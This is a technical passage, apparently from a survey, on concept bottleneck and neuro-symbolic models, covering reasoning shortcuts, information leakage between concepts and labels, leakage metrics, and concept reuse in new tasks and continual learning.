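| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Addition admits no shortcuts when the data contain every pair of digits, and most models did learn to read the digits. But the CBM needed a small entropy term in its loss to read them accurately. This term encourages the model to spread its predictions over all ten digits. Without it, label F1 was still 0.98, but concept F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.74. This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, which covers only models with the best possible fit. The version without the term gave the correct labels lower probabilities (an average negative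 log-likelihood of 0.26, compared with 0.11), which label F1 doesn't measure.

On the parity task, where the labels do not distinguish between digits of the same parity, no model had a concept F1 above 0.49. DeepProbLog had the right rule and predicted the labels almost perfectly, but its concept F1 was only 0.43. The self-explaining network used all ten digit values but scored only slightly higher, so near-zero collapse does not guarantee good concepts.

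The learned label predictors were also poor. Given the true digits, they had F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.54 on parity, where guessing would give about 0.5. A predictor that has received only two values in training cannot learn how to handle the other eight.

Clevr, a collection of computer-rendered scenes, gave similar results. Each scene contained two to four objects that differed in shape, colour, material and size, and three rules defined the classes. One class required a large cube and a large cylinder. All three models tested had a label F1 of 0.99, but their concept F1 was 0.25 for DeepProbLog, 0.22 for the probabilistic variant and 0.19 for the CBM. The rules use only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow, so the models could predict the labels without distinguishing the other six.

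### The bias towards simpler solutions

On parity, Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant both had a concept F1 of 0.07 and a collapse of 0.80. A reader that reports only whether a digit is odd or even would get exactly these scores. About 834 million readers keep the even digits apart from the odd ones, and only 90 of them use just two values. If training picked one of these readers at random, it would almost never pick one of the 90.

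Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias, the networks' tendency towards simple solutions. In this task, a reader that distinguishes all ten digits needs a label predictor with 100 correct table entries. A two-value reader needs only four correct entries, and far more tables work because the other 96 entries don't matter.

DeepProbLog provides weaker evidence of this bias. Its rule is fixed, so a simpler reader doesn't make its label predictor easier to learn. A random choice among the readers that fit the parity rule would use 6.7 of the ten values on average, which gives a collapse of about 0.33. DeepProbLog's average collapse is close to that, at 0.36.

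### Results on driving images

BDD-OIA contains real dashcam images labelled with four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as traffic lights, road signs and obstacles. Bortolotti and colleagues obtained a concept F1 of 0.44 with DeepProbLog and 0.43 with an unsupervised CBM. The concepts were about equally poor even though DeepProbLog merged most concept combinations (a collapse score of 0.88) and the CBM merged few (0.06). However, label F1 was only 0.69 for DeepProbLog and 0.62 for the CBM, so neither model fitted the task well, and some of the concept errors may reflect difficult images.

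The rsbench paper had earlier reported results on SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with the same concepts and rendered traffic scenes. DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 0.80 and a concept F1 of 0.49. Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, reached 0.82 and 0.46. Bortolotti and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network and then searched its internal representation for directions that corresponded to the concepts. The network's label F1 was 0.93, and the concepts recovered from it had an F1 of 0.44. DeepProbLog, which was given the traffic rules, therefore learned only slightly better concepts than those found in a network trained without them. The search can introduce errors, so the real difference may be even smaller.

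A CBM had the highest concept F1, 0.61, but it had received annotations for nine important concepts on about 700 images. Its label F1 was only 0.60, which the authors attribute to a linear label predictor that was too simple for the driving rules.

### Hiding parts of the image

A concept can match its annotations on every test image and still depend on the wrong evidence, as with the red-light detector that relies on brake lights. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) tests for this fault by changing parts of the image that should be irrelevant to the concept. For example, changing a bird's head should not affect the model's prediction of its tail colour.

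They began with artificial images that had a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent of one another, and every network reached perfect concept accuracy. They then used an optimisation procedure to alter everything in the image except one shape, changing the predicted probability of that shape's concept as much as possible. The probability shifted by at least 0.4 on average in every network and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

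Such an attack proves that the rest of the image *can* influence a concept, but ordinary images may never contain the patterns it creates. Hiding part of an image is a milder test. Raman and colleagues blacked out the region described by either the concept or an unrelated one, and measured the average change in the predicted probability. They did this for the shapes, CUB, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

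| Model | Shapes: own region / other region | CUB: own / other | COCO: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free CBM | not tested | 0.053 / 0.052 | not tested |

If a concept depends on the right evidence, the first number in each pair should be large and the second close to zero. The CBM came close to this on the artificial shapes, although the same seven-layer network had failed the adversarial test completely. On the bird photographs, hiding the relevant body part had almost the same effect as hiding an unrelated one. The network could still predict the colour of a tail hidden by a black patch, presumably from the rest of the bird.

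The CUB annotations probably encourage this. Every bird of a species has the same majority-vote values, so an extractor that recognises the species from its head can get the tail colour right without using the tail. Its prediction is scored as correct even when the tail is out of view.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept by a distribution over vectors, partly because the adversarial changes affected them less. The masking results are less encouraging. On the shapes, masking an unrelated region changed both models' predictions almost as much as masking the right one. On CUB, masking either region barely changed the predictions, so the visible tail contributed little to the predicted tail colour.

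### Concepts that usually occur together

A model can predict a bird's tail from the rest of the bird because the concepts are correlated. Raman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the fruit in a dataset are cherries. "Red fruit" and "round fruit" always have the same value, so an extractor cannot learn from the annotations which property belongs to which name.

Weaker correlations can also be enough if there are many of them. Raman and colleagues consider $s$ clues, each of which is a known value of some other concept. Every clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it is present, it gives the right value for the target concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They show that a predictor using only the clues can keep its error within

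$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, assuming the clues occur independently. With ten clues that are each present in 30% of images and right 95% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.08$. So a concept can reach 92% accuracy on images where its own region is completely hidden.

The problem shrinks as training covers more combinations of concepts. Raman and colleagues replaced an image with another that had the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest change in the prediction. When training covered half of the available combinations, this change fell to 0.06 for images with eight shapes and 0.14 for the two photograph collections. For photographs, the measure also includes ordinary mistakes, because the second image may show the concept less clearly.

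A simpler check is to take each pair of strongly correlated concepts and recompute the scores on only those images in the annotated sample where the two have different values. An extractor that has learned "red" instead of "round" will fail on green apples, even if its overall score is excellent. If the sample has no such images, one cannot tell from it which of the two the extractor has learned.

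### Looking at the units inside the extractor

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examine how the extractor arrives at a concept. Image networks contain filters, units that respond to particular visual patterns. Huang and colleagues sort the filters of one layer into 16 groups, putting together filters that tend to be active at the same time, and then compute each filter's correlation with each annotated concept.

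They compute two measures from these correlations. Group coherence is high if the filters in a group all correlate strongly with the same concept. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. The overall integrity score is $\sqrt{\text{coherence} \times \text{coverage}}$, so a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for the other.

You can't tell from concept accuracy how a network organises its evidence. On CUB, a plain CBM and a concept embedding model had similar concept accuracy (90.8% and 91.5%), but their integrity scores were 0.50 and 0.36. The embedding model's groups were more coherent (0.76 compared with 0.61), but its filters for a typical concept were more scattered, with a coverage of 0.17 compared with 0.41.

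A high integrity score may not make a concept trustworthy. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the score does not establish that the filters respond to the intended part of the image. If wings always appear against a blue background, a group of filters that all detect blue would score well for "wings". The comparison also uses only one training run per model, and 16 groups are too few to give each of the usual 112 bird concepts its own group.

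### Concept labels from foundation models

All of these checks assume that the annotations are right. Label-free CBMs and similar designs learn from machine-made annotations, including their mistakes. In a 2025 comparison of such designs, Debole and colleagues found that machine-made labels can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task, and that concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with other measures of concept quality. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that wrong labels from a foundation model can cause joint reasoning shortcuts.

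Label accuracy is a particularly poor test of whether these models' concepts mean what their names say. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built linear CBMs whose "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud". These models classified over 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Models that used a list of terms from Roman law were about as accurate.

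The explanation is a piece of linear algebra. In a label-free CBM, an image network turns the image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$. One matrix $W_c$ converts this vector into concept scores, and a second matrix $W_f$ converts the scores into labels:

$$W_f\,(W_c\,h(x)) = (W_f W_c)\,h(x) = W\,h(x)$$

The two steps amount to a single linear classifier $W$ on the image vector. If there are enough concepts, $W_f$ can compensate for almost any choice of $W_c$, so the concept names hardly affect the labels.

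Tapli and colleagues propose a check on the concept list before training. They score every concept against an image with a vision-language model, convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and compute their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, as expected from a relevant list. With four concepts, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The check can help reject a useless list, but it cannot detect a wrong label, because entropy is also low when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong concept.

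Finding wrong labels still takes human annotation. If people annotate the held-out sample before training starts, the builder can calculate the F1 of the vision-language model's labels for each concept, then drop or relabel the concepts with the lowest scores. The builder can later test the trained extractor on the same sample. Testing the extractor against more CLIP labels would only measure how well it imitates CLIP.

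## Finding extra information hidden in concept values

Comparing an extractor's predictions with the annotations usually involves rounding each prediction to yes or no, which discards information that the label predictor may be using. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common and every animal in both has fur. The extractor gives "fur" a value of 0.95 for every image of class A and 0.65 for every image of class B. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that answers A above 0.8 and B below it gets every label right, even though the presence of fur cannot distinguish the two classes. Rounding the values before passing them to the predictor turns them all into 1, so it answers A every time and label accuracy falls to 50%.

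Joint training favors this kind of leakage. The leaky extractor's concept loss (the negative log-probability of the true value) averages 0.24. An extractor that outputs 1 for every image has no concept loss, but its label loss cannot fall below 0.69, the loss of a coin flip. With a concept weight of $\lambda = 1$, the leaky solution has a much lower total loss, and it keeps the advantage until $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.9. A narrower gap between the two concept values reduces the concept loss further, to an average of only 0.03 for values of 0.99 and 0.95.

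### Where leakage comes from

Two workshop papers drew attention to the problem in 2021. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues) showed that label predictors can use extra information in concept probabilities. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues) compared joint, sequential and independent training. According to the summary in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), joint and sequential training tended to encode extra information about the input, and independent training came closest to the intended behaviour. But under all three regimes, the concepts often did not depend on meaningful parts of the image.

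Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked why label predictors do better with concept probabilities than with zeros and ones. They named two causes, one of which is an incomplete concept set, as in the fur example. In their version, cats and dogs share two concepts, fur and tail. The extractor gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, so the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

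The other cause is an extractor that cannot model how concepts depend on each other. Fur and scales exclude each other, but most extractors predict each concept separately. If an extractor gives each a probability of 0.5 for a blurred photograph, multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. A label predictor that receives the probabilities can learn that this pattern means "one or the other", but one that accepts only zeros and ones has to handle impossible combinations, such as fur with scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in sequence, so that the prediction for scales can depend on the one for fur.

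Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested a longer list of causes of leakage on three synthetic datasets (one of numerical tables and two of rendered shapes). Leakage rose when they lowered $\lambda$, and it was harder to remove from logits than from probabilities. When they deleted about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. A label predictor trained on the remaining true concepts reached 66% to 79% accuracy, compared with 100% on the full set. But CBMs with a low $\lambda$ still predicted the labels about as well as they had with the full set, because leaked information replaced the missing concepts.

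A label predictor that is too simple for the task can also cause leakage. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true values can compute this, but the extractor can change the values to make it possible:

| True concepts | Predicted values | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
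| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.3 now gives the right label every time, and every concept is still correct after rounding. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when they used a linear label predictor on a non-linear task. One of their three tasks, the tabular one, is questionable as a non-linear task, though. According to the formula they give, the label is 1 when the third concept and at least one of the other two are present, which a linear predictor can compute exactly.

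To find out which cause applies, they suggest training several label predictors on the true concepts before building the model. If a linear one does badly and a more flexible one does well, the label predictor was too simple. If even flexible ones do badly, the concept set is probably incomplete. Raising $\lambda$ often cannot fix either problem, and values above about 10 sometimes hurt label accuracy or even increased leakage.

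### What hard concepts cost

Concepts are "soft" if the label predictor receives probabilities or logits, and "hard" if it receives only zeros and ones. Hard concepts stop the leak in the fur example because 0.95 and 0.65 both become 1.

Rounding alone doesn't block every leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) notes that Mahinpei and colleagues still found leakage with hard concepts, though it was weaker. An extractor can still encode the class by getting certain concepts wrong. With 112 concepts, one such error per image lowers concept accuracy by less than a percentage point. Independent training removes the training pressure to make these errors, because the label loss never reaches the extractor and the label predictor learns only from true concept values. Parisini and colleagues reserve the name "hard CBM" for models trained this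 way.

They compared the label accuracy of hard CBMs with that of soft ones trained with a high $\lambda$:

| | Tables: soft / hard | dSprites: soft / hard | 3dshapes: soft / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete concepts | 98.8% / 99.0% | 93.5% / 94.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Incomplete concepts | 79.9% / 78.7% | 68.2% / 70.1% | 67.5% / 65.3% |
| Label predictor too simple | 77.6% / 71.3% | 98.3% / 92.8% | 99.8% / 85.4% |

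Models with hard concepts were clearly less accurate than those with soft concepts only when the label predictor was too simple. The differences in the second row are small because incomplete concepts lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model. A high $\lambda$ kept the soft concepts from leaking enough information to replace the missing ones.

On photographs, Galliamov and colleagues found that hard concepts moderately reduced label accuracy among jointly trained models, from 70.8% to 65.0% on CUB and from 87.6% to 85.3% on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

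Blocking leakage can reduce accuracy far more when the concepts reveal little about the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) sets up such a task with MPI3D, a collection of object images. An ordinary CBM predicted 99.9% of the labels correctly, but two designs that pass on only yes-or-no concept values predicted 24.2% correctly. Nearly all of the CBM's apparent success must have come from leakage.

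### Measuring leakage in bits

The fur example is easy to diagnose because there is one concept with two values. For real models, Parisini and colleagues use two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information $I(a; b)$ is the average amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. If $c_i$ is the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat c_i$ the predicted one, the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

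$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the fur example, the uncertainty about the label is one bit. The true concept removes none of this uncertainty and the predicted value removes all of it, so CTL is at its maximum of 1.

Interconcept leakage measures whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; S(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad S(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

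Dividing by the entropies keeps the score between 0 and 1. The subtraction matters because true concepts may also be related. For example, a bird's wing colour helps predict its tail colour, and a model that reproduces this relationship isn't leaking. Averaging over concepts or pairs gives one score per model, but the individual scores are often more useful because they show which concepts leak.

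Predicted values are continuous, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from a sample, using a nearest-neighbour method. For each image, the method finds the three images with the most similar pair of values, then counts how many images are at least that close on each value separately. If few are, the two values depend strongly on each other.

To test whether the leakage scores predict anything useful, they replaced all predicted concepts with true ones and measured label accuracy. They then calculated how far this fell short of the accuracy of a separate label predictor trained on true concepts. Two models for 3dshapes both had perfect concept and label accuracy, but one had no shortfall and the other fell short by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores correctly ranked the second model as worse.

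Across six datasets, with 60 or 70 trained models each, CTL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.48 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from 0.27 to 0.82. Computing this score involves training small networks to predict each true concept from the representation of another, and its value is well above zero even for hard CBMs. ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the older score on three of the six datasets, so Parisini and colleagues' claim that their scores systematically outperform it holds only for CTL. They also call the CTL correlation significant on every dataset, although one p-value is 0.059.

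CTL measures each concept separately, so it can miss a leak that requires two. Suppose the "fur" value varies widely from image to image, and the "tail" value is always 0.05 below it for cats and 0.05 above it for dogs. Comparing the two values identifies the animal, but neither does so alone, so CTL is close to zero. ICL would be high because each value almost determines the other, but a high ICL would not show that the two values together identify the label.

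Makonnen and colleagues avoid this gap by considering all concepts together:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

This is the information that the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known. Estimating it takes two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the predicted values. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses on new data. In the fur example, the first classifier does no better than chance and the second is always right, so the result is one bit.

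They tested the measure on synthetic data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates fell as the leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The results were steadier with larger datasets, and the sizes they tried ranged from 500 to 10,000 examples, so a few hundred annotated images are probably too few for a reliable estimate on real data, especially with many classes. The measure has also been tested much less on trained CBMs than CTL and ICL have.

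### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models give the label predictor a vector for each concept, which can hold much more extra information than a single number. Parisini and colleagues trained such models with 16-dimensional vectors. Vectors that represented only a yes-or-no concept would form two clusters, but these also separated by label at every setting tested. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label predicted it more accurately. Concept accuracy showed no such relationship.

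CTL and ICL don't work for these vectors, because estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore measured how much information the vectors contain about the label, without subtracting the information in the true concepts. The result is hard to interpret, since a useful concept should contain some information about the label. Their evidence on other concepts is stronger, because each vector contained information about them even in datasets where the true concepts had little or no relationship. Increasing $\lambda$ increased this information.

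Replacing predicted concepts with their true values doesn't expose this leakage either, because even the vector for a corrected concept depends on the image and can still contain information about the label. Parisini and colleagues found models that had severe leakage but lost no accuracy when every concept was replaced. They also cite an earlier CUB experiment in which concept embedding models kept nearly the same label accuracy with up to 90% of the concepts removed, which suggests that the predicted labels don't depend much on what those concepts mean.

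### Training against extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the word "bottleneck" is misleading, because ordinary training requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for any information in the value that the true concept cannot explain.

For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty pulls the logit towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. In the fur example, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of 2.94, which is almost on target, but 0.65 corresponds to 0.62. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the target, so it pushes the logit of 0.62 up towards 2.94. Training also adds random noise to each logit, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

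To test the method, they withheld some properties related to the label from the concept list. They then measured how much the model's concept values reduced the uncertainty about these properties for someone who already knew the true concepts. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the strongest penalty:

| | Hidden information: CBM / minimal | Label accuracy: CBM / minimal |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 24.9% |
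| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 17.6% | 73.8% / 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% / 2.4% | 77.6% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% / 0.7% | 91.1% / 88.7% |

The penalty removed all of the hidden information from the rendered shapes but very little from the CIFAR-10 photographs. Weaker penalties preserved more accuracy, but sometimes because the concept values still leaked the label. On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty reduced the hidden information to 2.5% and label accuracy stayed at 100%, even though yes-or-no concept values alone gave less than 30%. The measure could miss this leak because the hidden properties in this test were the colours of the floor and wall, not the label.

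Galliamov and colleagues penalise all information that the concepts carry about the image, including what they need to be correct, and rely on the concept and label losses to preserve the useful part. They report that label accuracy for soft, jointly trained CBMs rose from 70.8% to about 73% on CUB and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another photograph collection. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and several models became slightly worse.

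Their evidence that leakage fell is less convincing. On CUB, the penalty lowered the Oracle Impurity Score of soft joint models from 4.7 to 2.0. But a hard, independently trained CBM, which should leak least of all, scored 3.8, so the score must be measuring something besides leakage. Galliamov and colleagues also found that ordinary CBMs sometimes retained less information about the image than the regularised ones, although the penalty should reduce that information. The accuracy gains may be real, but they could have another cause.

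### Can leakage be harmless?

Almudévar and colleagues accept lower label accuracy in exchange for concepts without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against this trade-off in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, because most real concept sets are incomplete, so a model without leakage cannot be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model. He proposes keeping the extra information but storing it where it does no damage.

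His definition of benign leakage splits the representation of each concept $i$ into a part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label, $C$ the true concepts and $R$ all the residuals together. The subscript $-i$ means "all concepts except $i$". The leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$\textbf{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

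$$\textbf{Localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information in the image about the label that the true concepts don't provide. Localisation means that the overwritten part adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

The extractor that outputs 0.95 and 0.65 fails the first condition. It has no residual, so setting "fur" to 1 erases the class information. It would meet both conditions if it used two numbers, one that is 1 for every furry animal and another that is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. A person could then set the first number without affecting the second.

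Localisation is harder to satisfy when concepts and residuals interact. Suppose the driving model's only concept is "red light", and its residual records only whether there is a pedestrian, so the two are cleanly separated. If each hazard is present in half of the scenes, independently of the other, the true concept provides 0.31 bits about the decision on its own but 0.5 bits once the residual is known. Localisation requires these two amounts to be equal, which they would be if the residual also contained a copy of "red light" that was right about 85% of the time. Taken literally, the condition therefore rejects the clean model and accepts the one with the partial copy. Requiring only that the concept provide *at least* as much information when the residual is known as it does on its own would accept the clean model and still reject a residual with a perfect copy of the concept.

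Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that penalises wrong labels after all concepts have been set to their true values. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency, provided that the label predictor is flexible enough and interventions are already localised. He doesn't optimise localisation directly, but relies on simplicity bias. He hypothesises that it is easier for a network to use the corrected concept value than to store a second copy elsewhere, and his experiments give this some support.

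The main experiment used only 22 concepts from CUB. A CBM with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% label accuracy, while an independently trained CBM without them reached 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the larger model's labels. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each label predictor weighted most. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as for two independent CBMs with different random seeds (4.5). Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 matched.

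This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections, but weaker evidence that the explanations are intact. A list of the five largest weights can leave out hundreds of smaller ones whose combined effect is large, and the difference of 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model with incomplete concepts can explain its labels fully. But a hard, independently trained CBM computes its label from the listed concepts alone, so its list includes everything the label predictor used, even if it omits facts that matter for the correct answer.

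Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a model can satisfy both conditions and still respond poorly to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. His example is a CBM with additional unnamed units, trained without the extra loss term. He also accepts that leakage can make interventions fail on inputs unlike the training data.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. As a next step, Almudévar and colleagues propose a separate variable for label information that the concepts lack, so that the named concept values don't carry it. This variable would serve the same purpose as Espinosa Zarlenga's residual. Neither proposal justifies the 0.95 and 0.65 in the fur example, where a single number has to represent both the concept and the class.

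## Testing concepts on a new task

Information that leaks into a concept's value helps only a label predictor that has learned to use it. A reasoning shortcut gives the right labels only under rules that ignore the distinction it gets wrong. An extractor with either fault can therefore work perfectly in the model it was trained in and fail when someone reuses it in another.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with an autonomous ambulance that reuses the concepts of a self-driving car. The car's concept extractor labels pedestrians as red lights.

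### The driving concepts under an emergency rule

With only the two concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", the emergency rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian and otherwise go. Merge and Swap, which made no wrong decisions under the old rule, now each get two of the four scenes wrong:

| True scene (red, pedestrian) | Right decision | Merge reports | Decision with Merge | Swap reports | Decision with Swap |
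|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | go |
| (1, 0) | go | (1, 0) | go | (0, 1) | stop (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (1, 0) | go (wrong) | (1, 0) | go (wrong) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 0) | go (wrong) | (1, 1) | stop |

Merge never predicts a pedestrian, so the ambulance never stops. With Swap, the ambulance waits at a red light when nobody is on the road, and drives on when a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light. Exchanging the two concept names would fix Swap but not Merge.

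A new rule tests only the distinctions that affect its output. Of the 27 maps that fit the old rule, four also fit the emergency rule. All four label a lone red light correctly and detect every pedestrian, but three get the red light wrong in at least one scene with a pedestrian. Those three would fail if an ambulance also had to log every red light it passed.

Reuse can also make ordinary mispredictions cause more wrong decisions. Suppose an extractor detects every red light but misses one pedestrian in five, and half of the scenes with pedestrians also have a red light. Under the old rule, the red light still stops the car in that half, so the car wrongly drives on in 10% of the scenes with pedestrians. Under the emergency rule, this doubles to 20% because the red light no longer stops the car.

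Anyone with an annotated sample can test a new rule without collecting new images. Applying the rule to the true concept values gives the right labels, and applying it to the predicted values gives the labels the reused extractor would produce. For this comparison to be useful, the sample has to include the scenes where the old and new rules give different labels.

### Three sequences of tasks

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, gave reasoning shortcuts their name and measured what they do to later tasks. In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another and can store only a few examples from earlier ones. Neural networks tend to lose old skills in the process, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The experiments used three sequences:

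- **Digit sums without shortcuts.** There are nine tasks. One contains pairs of digits that add up to 0 or 1, the next contains sums of 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 and 17.
- **Digit sums with shortcuts.** One task contains only 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. The other contains all pairs of odd digits.
- **Rendered objects.** Each image shows two objects, and the label says whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. There are five tasks, each with two colours and two shapes that appear in no other task.

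On the sequence without shortcuts, DeepProbLog and a CBM both got about 96% of the labels and 99% of the concepts right when trained on all nine tasks at once. DeepProbLog had no concept annotations, and the CBM had them for 10% of the examples.

Learning the tasks one at a time was harder, even with the best method for preserving old knowledge. DeepProbLog then classified 84.5% of digits correctly and got 71.9% of sums right, about what one would expect if both digits have to be right ($0.845^2 \approx 0.71$). The CBM classified 78.1% of digits correctly, which should have given about 61% of sums, but it got only 38.0% right. The rest of the loss must come from its label predictor. Marconato and colleagues explain that this predictor is learned and forgets old sums, whereas DeepProbLog's addition rule cannot change.

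### Unseen combinations of familiar concepts

For the two sequences with shortcuts, the researchers built extra test sets from combinations that never occurred in training, such as an even digit with an odd one. A model with the right concepts and rule should handle these easily.

The even digits show why a shortcut fails here. Every training pair takes one digit from {0, 2, 4} and one from {6, 8}. Adding the same number to every digit in the first group and subtracting it from every digit in the second leaves all the sums unchanged. Any number from 0 to 5 keeps the values between 0 and 9, so six readings fit, and only one of them is correct. The odd-digit task doesn't narrow this down because it contains no even digits.

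Models often learned the shift of 5, reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this happens because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and once 4 has the wrong value, the sums determine the others. These models get every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong by five, so 4 + 1 comes out as 10. Of the 36 pairs of digits missing from training, they get only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right.

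Models trained without concept annotations had an accuracy of around 10% on the unseen digit pairs, ranging from 3% to 13% across eight training methods. Shortcuts were probably not the only reason for the low accuracy, because these models were also right on only 36% to 62% of the sums from the two training tasks.

The rendered objects give clearer evidence. One standard method, which stores old examples and retrains on them, reached 85.5% label accuracy on the five tasks but got only 11.1% of the concepts right. Its label accuracy on unseen combinations was 23.2%, and most other methods also scored about 25%.

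The labels in this sequence contain very little information about colours. Within a task, a reader only has to give two colours different values, and with ten values available there are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ways to do this. It can therefore fit all five tasks in $90^5$ (about 5.9 billion) ways, and fewer than one in a thousand of them keep all ten colours apart. For example, a reader might report green objects as red and blue objects as grey, because green and blue never appear alongside red and grey.

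If a reader used the same two colours and the same two shapes for every task, two objects from different tasks would appear to differ in colour half the time, in shape half the time, and in both a quarter of the time. Every image in the extra test set shows two objects that differ in both, so this reader would score about 25%, close to what the researchers measured. Random guessing among the four answers would give the same score. However, a model that always answered "neither" would score 100%, so a high score on this test set means little without good concept accuracy.

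### Concept rehearsal

Methods against forgetting usually store some old examples with their labels or the model's old label predictions, and mix them into later training. This keeps the labels right, but it can't protect the concepts from a shortcut that gives the same labels. Marconato and colleagues therefore store the predicted concept probabilities as well, and penalise the model for departing from them. They call the method COOL, and its additional loss is

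$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,\,q,\,y)\,\in\, M}\Big[\,\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,q(c \mid x)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\log p(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is a batch of stored examples, $q$ holds the concept probabilities that the earlier model gave for the image, and $p$ is the current model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models' concept probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The last term is the usual loss on old labels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

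Keeping the concepts stable limits how much the model can forget. With a fixed rule, the probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of the concept combinations that lead to it, so it cannot change by more than those probabilities change in total. Marconato and colleagues derive the bound

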